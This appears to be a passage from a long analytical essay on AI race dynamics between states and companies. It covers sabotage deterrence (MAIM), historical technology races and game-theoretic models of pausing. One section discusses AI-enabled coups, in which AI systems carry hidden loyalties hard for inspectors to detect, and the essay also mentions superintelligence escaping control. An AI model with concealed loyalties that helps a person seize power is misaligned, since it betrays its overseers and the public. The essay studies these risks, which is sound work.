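There is little direct evidence about what governments would do. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players don't have to live with a real nuclear war, so these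 results are better evidence of how belief in a first-mover advantage changes people's reasoning than of how often it would lead to an attack.

Mueller gives reasons to expect less violence. China might be content to let the United States build superintelligence first, then steal the research and put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company. But he warns that governments will act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could start a war as easily as a well-founded fear.

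### Whether the leader would use its advantage

A country with a decisive advantage wouldn't have to use it. The United States didn't conquer the Soviet Union while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. But its rivals today can't be sure it would show the same restraint with superintelligence, and that uncertainty is enough to make them consider an attack.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure them. A promise alone would do little, because a government that planned to dominate the world would make the same promise. Staking money or reputation on the promise makes it more believable, but only if the government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain. If superintelligence made the country vastly richer, a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial by then. The officials who made the promise might also have left office, or changed their minds once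 they had the power to break it.

The task is easier if rivals are unsure about the technology. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. If American restraint lowered the last figure to 10 percent, the overall risk would drop to 2.5 percent, which might be too small to justify a war. A plan that opens by calling for global dominance in AI probably raises the last figure.

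### Whether racing serves anyone's interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the danger of war, misuse and loss of control. Making AI do what its developers intend would deal with only some of these dangers. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. The first country's payoffs are now:

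| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

These payoffs alone don't support their conclusion. Racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but any numbers ranked in the same order have this problem.

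Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back. Suppose the rival would hold back 20 percent of the time if the country raced. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average, and holding back is worth more only if it raises the rival's chance of holding back above 47 percent. That is a large increase, though a smaller one would be enough if a race were more dangerous than the table assumes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, partly because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

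They argued that restraint could still work because no real race to AGI had begun by July 2025. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, and researchers still moved between companies and countries. The American government has since become much more openly committed to racing. But in October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American restraint might yet make a difference.

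Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows why a frightened government might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is then the safer choice, unless an agreement lowers the chance of a Chinese system below 10 percent.

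### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also stop one another from racing by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and no state would try because it would know this.

The sabotage could start with spying and cyberattacks and escalate to destroying data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja think both conditions hold now. The largest data centers are hard to hide or move underground, most AI companies have weak security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

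MAIM's name resembles mutual assured destruction, but MAIM would stop a project before it was finished, while nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

One objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, worry that a country could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific trigger, a large group of AI systems doing AI research without human help. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to act. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks.

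Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that threats of sabotage would be believable. In 2018 the United States declared it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk nuclear retaliation. The sabotage might also fail, since a country can rebuild a data center or train its model somewhere else.

Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raised a more basic problem. A country loses its project whether it gives up or is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage has a 90 percent chance of working. If failure is no worse than giving up, trying is worth 10 and giving up is worth nothing. Sabotage would have to do more than 11 units of additional harm to deter the attempt, so the threat has to include more than the loss of the project, such as a wider war.

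Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A country that expected sabotage would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down, and might choose less alarming methods. Their strongest reply is that rivals will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it, so it is better to agree on warnings and limits beforehand. But a theory that makes sabotage seem normal might encourage a hesitant government to try it.

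Even a successful arrangement would probably be temporary. As software and chips improve, a country will need fewer chips to build the same system, and may be able to spread them among many small sites. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such proposals assume there is a level of progress that outsiders can both detect and stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if AI companies became very good at resisting spies and hackers, their rivals could threaten them only with missiles. They still think deterrence deserves further study, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war.

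RAND researchers have suggested relying less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defenses against rivals' AI weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with restraint on both sides. These plans partly conflict with MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja don't want countries to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see it as preparation for a bid to dominate. Hardening a data center protects it from reckless attacks, but also makes it harder for rivals to stop a reckless owner.

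### Seizing power inside a country

Nuclear weapons may protect China from the United States, but they don't protect Americans from their own government or from an American AI company. A government or company whose AI lead is too small to let it conquer another country might therefore still be able to take over its own country.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. As Fearon summarizes it, the people who might seize power include heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. They could create a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person, perhaps in ways others would find hard to detect. Those systems might control armies of robots and drones.

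A head of state already commands the armed forces and could openly replace the soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. The head of an AI company has no army, so an AI system with a hidden loyalty would be more useful to them. The company could sell the system to the armed forces, wait until they depended on it, and then use it against the government.

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would make a successful coup far more likely, so they argue that the system would need to put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, as a good soldier would. A race makes this harder to arrange because it encourages secrecy and leaves little time for public oversight.

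A coup of this kind faces several obstacles. The armed forces would first have to adopt AI on a large scale, which would give inspectors time to look for hidden loyalties in the systems. The armed forces could also buy from several companies, so that no single supplier controlled everything. Neither precaution would offer much protection against a president who could choose the inspectors and the suppliers.

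A president wouldn't need the world's best AI to seize power. A system good enough to replace disobedient soldiers would be enough, even if it were a year behind another country's, as long as nobody at home had a comparable system to use against the president. Finishing first matters more to a company that wants to seize power, because the government could otherwise buy something better from a competitor.

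## What drove past technology races and what the winners gained

Supporters of an AI race sometimes cite earlier races as models. Rendall and colleagues report that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In its AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, the Trump administration compares its goal to winning the space race.

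The table compares eight technologies, using the date of the first working ship, test, flight, landing or draft.

| Technology | Who finished first | Was the feared rival racing? | How soon a rival caught up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Yes, but more slowly than Britain feared | 3 years |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Germany was not | 4 years (Soviet Union) |
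| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Yes | 3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 1957 | It tested early but built few | 15 months |
| Supersonic airliner | Soviet Union, 1968 | Yes | 2 months |
| Moon landing | United States, 1969 | Yes | Never |
| Human genome | Tie, 2000 | Yes | – |
| Biological weapons after 1969 | Soviet Union | The United States had stopped | – |

### The atomic bomb and the German threat

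Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler were among the first to fear a German bomb. One of them, Leo Szilard, arranged for Albert Einstein to send President Roosevelt a warning in August 1939. The refugees mainly wanted an American or British bomb so that Hitler couldn't threaten the world with the only one.

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago, wrote that if the Germans knew as much as the Americans, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. He had no intelligence about the German work, and his warning helped the case for speeding up the American project. But his guess was reasonable, because German physicists had seen the same possibilities at about the same time.

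That summer, however, the American government began building factories for a bomb, while the German government kept only a small research programme on reactors. The Germans had decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and that nobody else was likely to finish one either.

The Allies learned this slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, partly because it had found no sign of the huge factories a bomb would require. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that he couldn't rely on this while any real possibility of a German bomb remained. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

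In November 1944 an Allied mission searched the papers of German scientists in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later called the findings irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. In a statement quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, he noted that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring, when the Allies had captured Germany's scientists and uranium.

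Groves's caution is easy to defend if wasted money is the only downside counted. Suppose a German monopoly would have been 1,000 times as bad as wasting the rest of the project's budget. Continuing then made sense if the chance of a German bomb was above 0.1 percent, and no intelligence report could show that it was lower. Musk's rule that it is better to overestimate competitors follows the same reasoning. This calculation leaves out the danger that the bomb would start an arms race with the Soviet Union, which already worried the physicist Niels Bohr. Anyone who included that danger would have needed a much higher chance of a German bomb to justify continuing.

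### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, at the end of 1944. In an interview in the National Security Archive, he said that soon after he arrived, the size of the American effort convinced him that Germany couldn't be close to a bomb. He reasoned that if the task was this hard for a country with its resources intact, it was surely beyond one under heavy bombing.

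In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat also recalls Groves saying at a dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was writing four decades later and didn't claim to remember the exact words. If his recollection is right, the head of the project already saw the Soviet Union as a rival while Germany was still the official reason for building the bomb.

Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat asked why they stayed. Most often, they wanted to find out whether their calculations were correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A few agreed that the project should stop, but feared that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that scientists with any of these reasons were a minority, and that most of the staff were happy to let others decide how to use their work.

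It was also hard to object openly. Security officers had a file of allegations that Rotblat planned to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. They conceded the file was worthless but still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. According to the CERN Courier, few people at the laboratory questioned whether to carry on, although it was common knowledge that Japan lacked the resources to build a bomb.

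Racing in 1942 was therefore much easier to justify than continuing in late 1944. If the Germans had chosen differently, American restraint could have been disastrous. But by the time the Americans learned they had no rival, they had spent most of the money and found other reasons to finish.

### How long the monopoly lasted

After the war only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials wanted to know how long this would last. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects their predictions, including these:

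| Who made the prediction | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1952–55, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in secret |
| Physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

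The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

Groves knew more secrets than almost anyone else, but some of his estimates were among the least accurate. He knew that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and doubted that the ruined Soviet economy could build a nuclear industry. As Gordin points out, these obstacles did slow the Soviets down. But uranium turned out to be fairly common, and spies had told the Soviets a great deal about the American design. Stalin could also put the bomb ahead of civilians' basic needs without much fear of unrest.

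American leaders had therefore overestimated Germany and underestimated the Soviet Union. In both cases, the physicists were roughly right about what their foreign colleagues could work out. The bigger mistakes were about how much the two governments would choose to spend. The same problem arises with AI, because counting China's chips gives some idea of what the country could build but not of what its leaders will decide to build.

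### What the monopoly bought

The four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb was at first less decisive than it sounds, because the United States had very few bombs and could hardly deliver them. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, gives the stockpile as 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and these had to fly from bases abroad.

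Assembling one bomb took 39 people nearly two days. Together, the teams could prepare only two bombs a day, so they would have needed almost a month to get the 50 bombs in the 1948 stockpile ready. Late that year, General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack. Half of the practice runs missed by about two miles or more, too far for a bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima to destroy its target.

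The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union, partly out of restraint and partly because it would have had to fight something like the Second World War again. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in two to six months. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for a long time, and then raise an army large enough to take Europe back.

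The American monopoly on nuclear weapons may have made Stalin more cautious. In 1945 and 1946 the Soviets gave up a plan to occupy part of Japan, withdrew from Iran and dropped their demands on Turkey. But the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the war, and its economy was far smaller than America's, so it had good reasons to avoid another war anyway.

The American nuclear monopoly didn't stop the Soviets from blockading West Berlin in June 1948 to try to prevent the creation of a West German state. But they could have ruined the Western airlift by jamming its radar and chose not to, and they let food and coal reach West Berlin from their own zone. They gave up the blockade in 1949. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes some of this restraint to fear of nuclear war, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence of how the bomb influenced Soviet decisions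 about Berlin.

The American monopoly also gave Stalin a reason to build his own bomb. He ordered a crash programme soon after Hiroshima and told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". American leaders had wanted a bomb in 1942 for almost the same reason. The four-year American lead did not loosen Stalin's control of Eastern Europe, and winning the race had created a more determined rival than Germany had been.

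### The hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

The Soviet test led straight to a race for the hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic one. In October 1949 a committee of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against a crash programme to build it. They thought the prize gap was small because the United States could deter a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. President Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and approved the programme in January 1950.

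This time the fear was justified, because Soviet physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, one of the most important, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. The case is therefore good evidence for people who doubt that one country's restraint leads its rivals to hold back.

The hydrogen bomb race is weaker evidence that finishing first was valuable. The first American device, tested in November 1952, was the size of a small building and useless as a weapon. The Soviets tested a smaller bomb of a different design nine months later, and a true equivalent in 1955. Herbert York, who ran one of the American weapons laboratories in the 1950s, later argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still caught up in time. But York knew the dates of the Soviet tests, which Truman couldn't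 have known when he had to decide.

The fear of a "missile gap" was much less accurate. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, perhaps enough to destroy America's bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

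In 1961 satellite photographs helped show that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who was then working on nuclear strategy at RAND, the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about 40. Khrushchev had decided against mass-producing his first missile model, which was clumsy.

The discovery didn't stop the American build-up, which reached more than 1,000 missiles by the late 1960s. Khrushchev's bluff had given him some of the prestige of a lead, but it also helped put the Soviet Union far behind. In 1962 he tried to narrow the gap by sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

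### Dreadnoughts and the Moon

When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made every older battleship obsolete, including its own. But the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so Britain's large lead in older ones would soon have lost much of its value anyway.

Three years later, British ministers feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and Britain ordered eight dreadnoughts in one year instead of four. Winston Churchill, who had opposed the larger order, later noted that the secret German ships had never existed. But he also admitted he had been wrong about the wider danger, because war came in 1914 and Britain needed its fleet. A decision based on a mistaken belief about a rival can therefore still turn out well.

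Britain began the First World War with about 50% more dreadnoughts than Germany. This kept the German fleet mostly in port and helped Britain blockade Germany. Britain led because it had the shipyards and tax revenue to build more ships year after year, and by the time the war began it hardly mattered that Britain had built the first dreadnought.

The Moon race was mainly about prestige. In November 1962 President Kennedy told the head of NASA that he wasn't that interested in space, and that the point of the programme was to beat the Soviets. The Soviet Union didn't commit to landing a person on the Moon until 1964, and its Moon rocket failed in all four launches.

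Both sides took risks to save time. A fire during a test killed three American astronauts in January 1967. Three months later, a Soviet cosmonaut died in a new spacecraft whose three uncrewed tests had all gone wrong.

The United States won the race to the Moon, and the Soviets never landed anyone there. But winning gave it no control over the Moon, since a 1967 treaty barred countries from claiming territory there. The race had a definite goal, and reaching it removed the main reason to continue. Congress had begun cutting NASA's budget before the first landing, and NASA later cancelled the last three missions it had planned.

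### Races for money

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish sequencing the human genome in 2005. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, that promised to finish in 2001. Celera planned to sell access to its data and patent some of the genes it found. The public project responded by bringing its deadlines forward, and the two sides announced rough drafts together at the White House in June 2000.

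The genome race gave scientists a usable draft sooner, but Celera was already losing its chance to profit from selling the data. The public researchers released new data within 24 hours, partly so that no company could own the genome, and few customers will keep paying for something they will soon get free. Venter left in 2002, and Celera moved into developing drugs. Open-weight developers may similarly reduce AI companies' sales by giving models away.

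Celera held its rights to genes only briefly, but the economist Heidi Williams found that these rights reduced later research and product development on those genes by about 20 to 30 percent.

Supersonic airliners were a worse investment. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and Kennedy announced an American competitor the following year to avoid leaving the market to Europe. The Soviet Tu-144 flew first, two months before Concorde. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973, and the model carried passengers on a regular route for less than a year.

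The competitors in the race to build a supersonic airliner were right about one another's plans but overestimated what winning would be worth. Concorde won, in the sense that it stayed in service until 2003, but only British Airways and Air France ever bought it, and the British and French governments never recovered the cost of developing it. Congress stopped funding the American plane in 1971. Boeing, which would have built it, went on to sell more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

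Some leads have lasted and paid well. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML has been the only seller of those machines since it developed them. Its rivals can read about the physics but can't easily copy its suppliers or its engineers' practical experience. Arbel and Tokson think AI knowledge spreads more easily. If they are right, a lead in making the chips that AI runs on is more durable than a lead in AI itself.

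### Giving up biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. Such weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's advisers also worried that developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction would help poorer countries more than it helped the United States.

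In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials apparently believed the Americans were cheating too. Western governments had no detailed account of the programme until one of its leading scientists defected in 1989.

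This is about the strongest example for people who distrust agreements with rivals, because the United States stopped while its rival sped up and deceived it for years. But the United States doesn't seem to have lost anything important by stopping. The Soviets spent heavily on weapons that gave them no visible influence over American policy and killed some of their own citizens.

American restraint was safe largely because a Soviet lead in biological weapons gave little advantage against a country with nuclear weapons. A government that expected superintelligence to make its nuclear weapons useless couldn't conclude from this case that restraint would be safe.

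### Ding's argument for spreading technology

Each race so far was for a single weapon, product or achievement. AI may be more like electricity, which changed almost every industry. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading such general-purpose technologies through their economies faster than their rivals do, and that inventing them first matters much less. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* compares this process to a marathon and contrasts it with the older view that a country becomes dominant by sprinting ahead in a few leading industries.

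Ding's evidence comes mainly from three industrial revolutions:

| Period | Who the older view favours | Who did best | Ding's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Britain, for its lead in industries such as cotton | Britain | Many trained mechanics spread machinery through the economy |
| Second Industrial Revolution | Germany, for its lead in chemicals | United States | Machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through its factories |
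| Computers, late 20th century | Japan, for its lead in electronics | United States | Computers spread more widely through its businesses |

The British case fits both theories, so the other two cases matter more. According to a review quoted in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press), American companies pioneered less than a third of the relevant innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars, the four industries that supposedly made the United States the leading economy. Golder and Tellis similarly found, for brands, that the companies that came to lead a market were rarely its pioneers.

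Ding thinks the most important condition is a large supply of people with ordinary engineering skills. A few brilliant inventors are not enough, because thousands of companies have to work out how to use their inventions. In the first industrial revolution, British workers could attend evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the third, American universities set up computer science departments.

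*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a panel discussion of Ding's book. Daniel Drezner found the history persuasive but doubted that a government could use it, because it is hard to tell in advance which technologies will matter everywhere, and the benefits can take decades to appear, after today's leaders have left office. Ding replied that researchers can already make rough predictions, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology.

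Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted a clearer account of which institutions help a technology spread, because without one, people may assume that a country's institutions were good just because the country succeeded. Wei and Solingen also asked whether ambitious governments spread technology because they want power, in which case that ambition might explain both the institutions and the spread.

David Kang offered Japan's much smaller population as a simpler explanation for its failure to overtake the United States. Ding replied that Japan was a serious challenger, with income per person that peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and a total economy that reached 71 percent of America's. These figures can't have been measured in the same way, because Ding also says Japan had about half as many people, and half the population at 85 percent of the income makes an economy only about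 43 percent as large. Kang's objection is therefore stronger than Ding's reply suggests, and it weakens one of the two cases that best separate the theories.

The Second Industrial Revolution remains good evidence that a country can lead without inventing most of what it uses. If AI follows the same pattern, countries will differ little in how much they gain from it. Ding thinks that the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy, but that its government worries too much about keeping inventions from China and too little about training people.

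But a country can only spread a technology it has access to. American factories could buy or copy European machines, whereas the owner of a superintelligent system might refuse to sell it. AI might also spread without a large supply of trained engineers if it could do their work. Wei and Solingen raise this possibility when they ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers so quickly and could copy itself.

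### Limits of the comparison

Eight technologies are too few to show how often a racer is wrong about its rival or how much a winner usually gains. They also aren't independent, because five of the races were part of the Cold War and reflect the same two governments' fears and habits.

The cases are also included because almost all of them involved a race. Historians have less to write about when a country was so far ahead that nobody tried to catch up, or when two rivals quietly decided that a weapon wasn't worth building. A list of famous races will therefore miss some of the easiest victories and some of the most successful restraint, and make rivalry look more common than it is.

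Secrecy also distorts the record. We know the German bomb project was small because the Allies captured its papers and scientists, and we know about the Soviet biological weapons largely from defectors. Historians may still be wrong about programmes that nobody has exposed.

None of the winners risked losing control to the technology itself. Rendall and colleagues note that arms racers have always risked being overtaken or starting a war, but that a machine more intelligent than its owners would be a new kind of danger. Atomic bombs had no goals of their own, so the American monopoly on them is no evidence of whether the first owner of a superintelligence could keep control of it.

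An atomic bomb also could not help design a better bomb. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast that AI could produce a century of technological progress in ten years. At that pace, a lead of about five months would bring as much progress as the four years of the American monopoly. But the United States spent most of those four years making bombs, converting aircraft and training crews. A five-month lead would be worth more than the American monopoly only if AI could speed up that kind of work as well as research.

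## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Whether an agreement to slow down would hold depends on both the size of the first-mover advantage and how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing. Supporters of racing often argue from the advantage alone. The United States could safely give up biological weapons on its own, but they say superintelligence is different. If the winner takes everything, they argue, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so any agreement would collapse.

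### Two equal states

Suppose two equally capable states want superintelligence, and each can race or pause. Pausing here means building it with every precaution, so a state that pauses may still finish first, and its system never causes a catastrophe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing one. If both states make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time.

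A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe gives both states a payoff of −C. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C) + 0.1 × (1 − W).

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), pausing together is worth 0.5 and racing while the rival pauses is worth 0.765 − 0.135C. Racing alone is therefore better only if C is below about 2, meaning that the gap between losing and catastrophe is less than about twice the gap between winning and losing. If the loser still gets 0.8 (W = 0.2), pausing together is worth 0.9 and racing alone is worth at most 0.845, when C = 0. In this example, racing alone can be better only if W is above about a third.

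A rival that races changes the comparison. With W = 1, racing against it is better than pausing until C reaches about 22, because pausing gives up most of the chance of winning and removes little of the danger. The table shows what one state can expect when the winner takes everything:

| | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
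| C = 5 | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| C = 25 | 0.50 | −2.61 | −3.28 | −3.33 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a coordination game. In the third, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does. So even if the winner takes all, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does only for a government that considers defeat nearly as bad as catastrophe. Aschenbrenner sees defeat this way because he fears a dictatorship that might never fall, which helps explain why he and his critics can agree about the danger and still disagree about racing.

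In the coordination game, whether a player should pause depends on how likely the rival is to pause. For pausing to be the better choice, that probability must be above 80 percent at C = 2.5, 38 percent at C = 5, and 14 percent at C = 10. Doubts about a rival's good faith therefore matter most to people who are only moderately worried about catastrophe.

### Leaders and followers

This example is a simplified version of a model that Roussel and colleagues published in May 2026. They let one state be ahead, and work out how large C must be before each state prefers to pause. This gives four possible situations:

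| Situation | What the states prefer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both would rather pause | A stable pause |
| Trust | Each will pause if the other does | A pause or a race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses, but the follower races | A one-sided race |
| Preemption | Both would rather race | A race |

Suppose the winner takes everything, C is 2, and the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. With the model's main settings, a follower that races alone raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent and its expected payoff from 0.10 to 0.18, so it races. The leader still does better by pausing, with an expected payoff of 0.57 instead of 0.47, because it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to cause a catastrophe itself. This is Subversion. If C rises to 4, the follower pauses too, but two equal states with the same C would still need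 to trust each other.

The model is therefore a better argument for a wide American lead than for a narrow one, but it also supports the worry that American caution would encourage China to sprint. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive to equal rivals, because cutting corners then adds less to their chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues call pausing a moratorium, but in their model someone still builds superintelligence, just more carefully, so it fits a slowdown better than a ban. They also argue that a stable moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control. They have good evidence about public opinion. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Their evidence about governments is weaker because it relies on steps such as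 President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump has since rescinded.

### Choosing again every year

Abraham and colleagues extend their RAND model to a race in which two countries keep choosing their pace until one reaches AGI. In the meantime, both earn money from AI, and the amount may depend on their pace.

In the model's first example, a country that raced alone gained 2 in extra winnings and lost 1 to shared danger, for a net gain of 1 when AGI arrived. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that AGI arrives, and each country has to pick one pace and keep to it. Holding back together is stable if the slower pace earns a country at least 0.11 more per year than racing alone would. If the yearly chance is 50 percent, the slower pace has to earn at least 1 more per year. An agreement is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close, which is also when people are most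 likely to want one.

AI companies probably earn more on the way to superintelligence by moving fast, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. But if companies slowed down together, they could spend less on computing power, so a joint slowdown might cost each of them less than slowing down alone.

Countries that can change pace can also each promise to hold back until the other races, and then to race forever. If both care enough about the future and AGI isn't imminent, this threat can keep them to an agreement. It works only if each can tell when the other has broken its promise. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favoring speed until countries share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate. This conclusion is more a judgement about today's world than a result of the model, which doesn't measure the first-mover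 advantage or the harm a catastrophe would do.

### When companies can see each other stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that two companies will both stop once the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit, if each can immediately see the other stop. A company that stops at that point knows its rival will follow, so it doesn't have to worry about falling behind.

Companies would still stop if there were a first-mover advantage, but at a higher level of danger. In one of the paper's examples, companies that always split the market evenly would stop when the danger reached a rate of 0.3. If time is measured in years, that means a 26 percent chance of disaster within a year. If the leader gets a larger share of the market, the companies may continue until the rate reaches 0.8, which means a 55 percent chance within a year.

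A company that stops racing loses ground until its rival notices, and the rival's research remains dangerous in the meantime. If this delay is on average longer than (λ − α + β)/(rα), the race can sustain itself forever. Here λ is the yearly rate of disaster, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future.

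With Fudenberg and Koh's values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the delay would have to be longer than 15 years, or about four years with a milder danger (λ = 0.15, α = 0.14 and β = 0.05). Companies would surely notice sooner, so slow detection doesn't seem to be the main obstacle if each is sure that the other wants to stop.

Distrust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With their original values and an average delay of two years, there are three possibilities:

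| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 percent | Neither company ever stops, and disaster is certain |
| 9 to 17 percent | Both may stop at once, or neither may ever stop |
| Above 17 percent | Two willing companies will probably stop |

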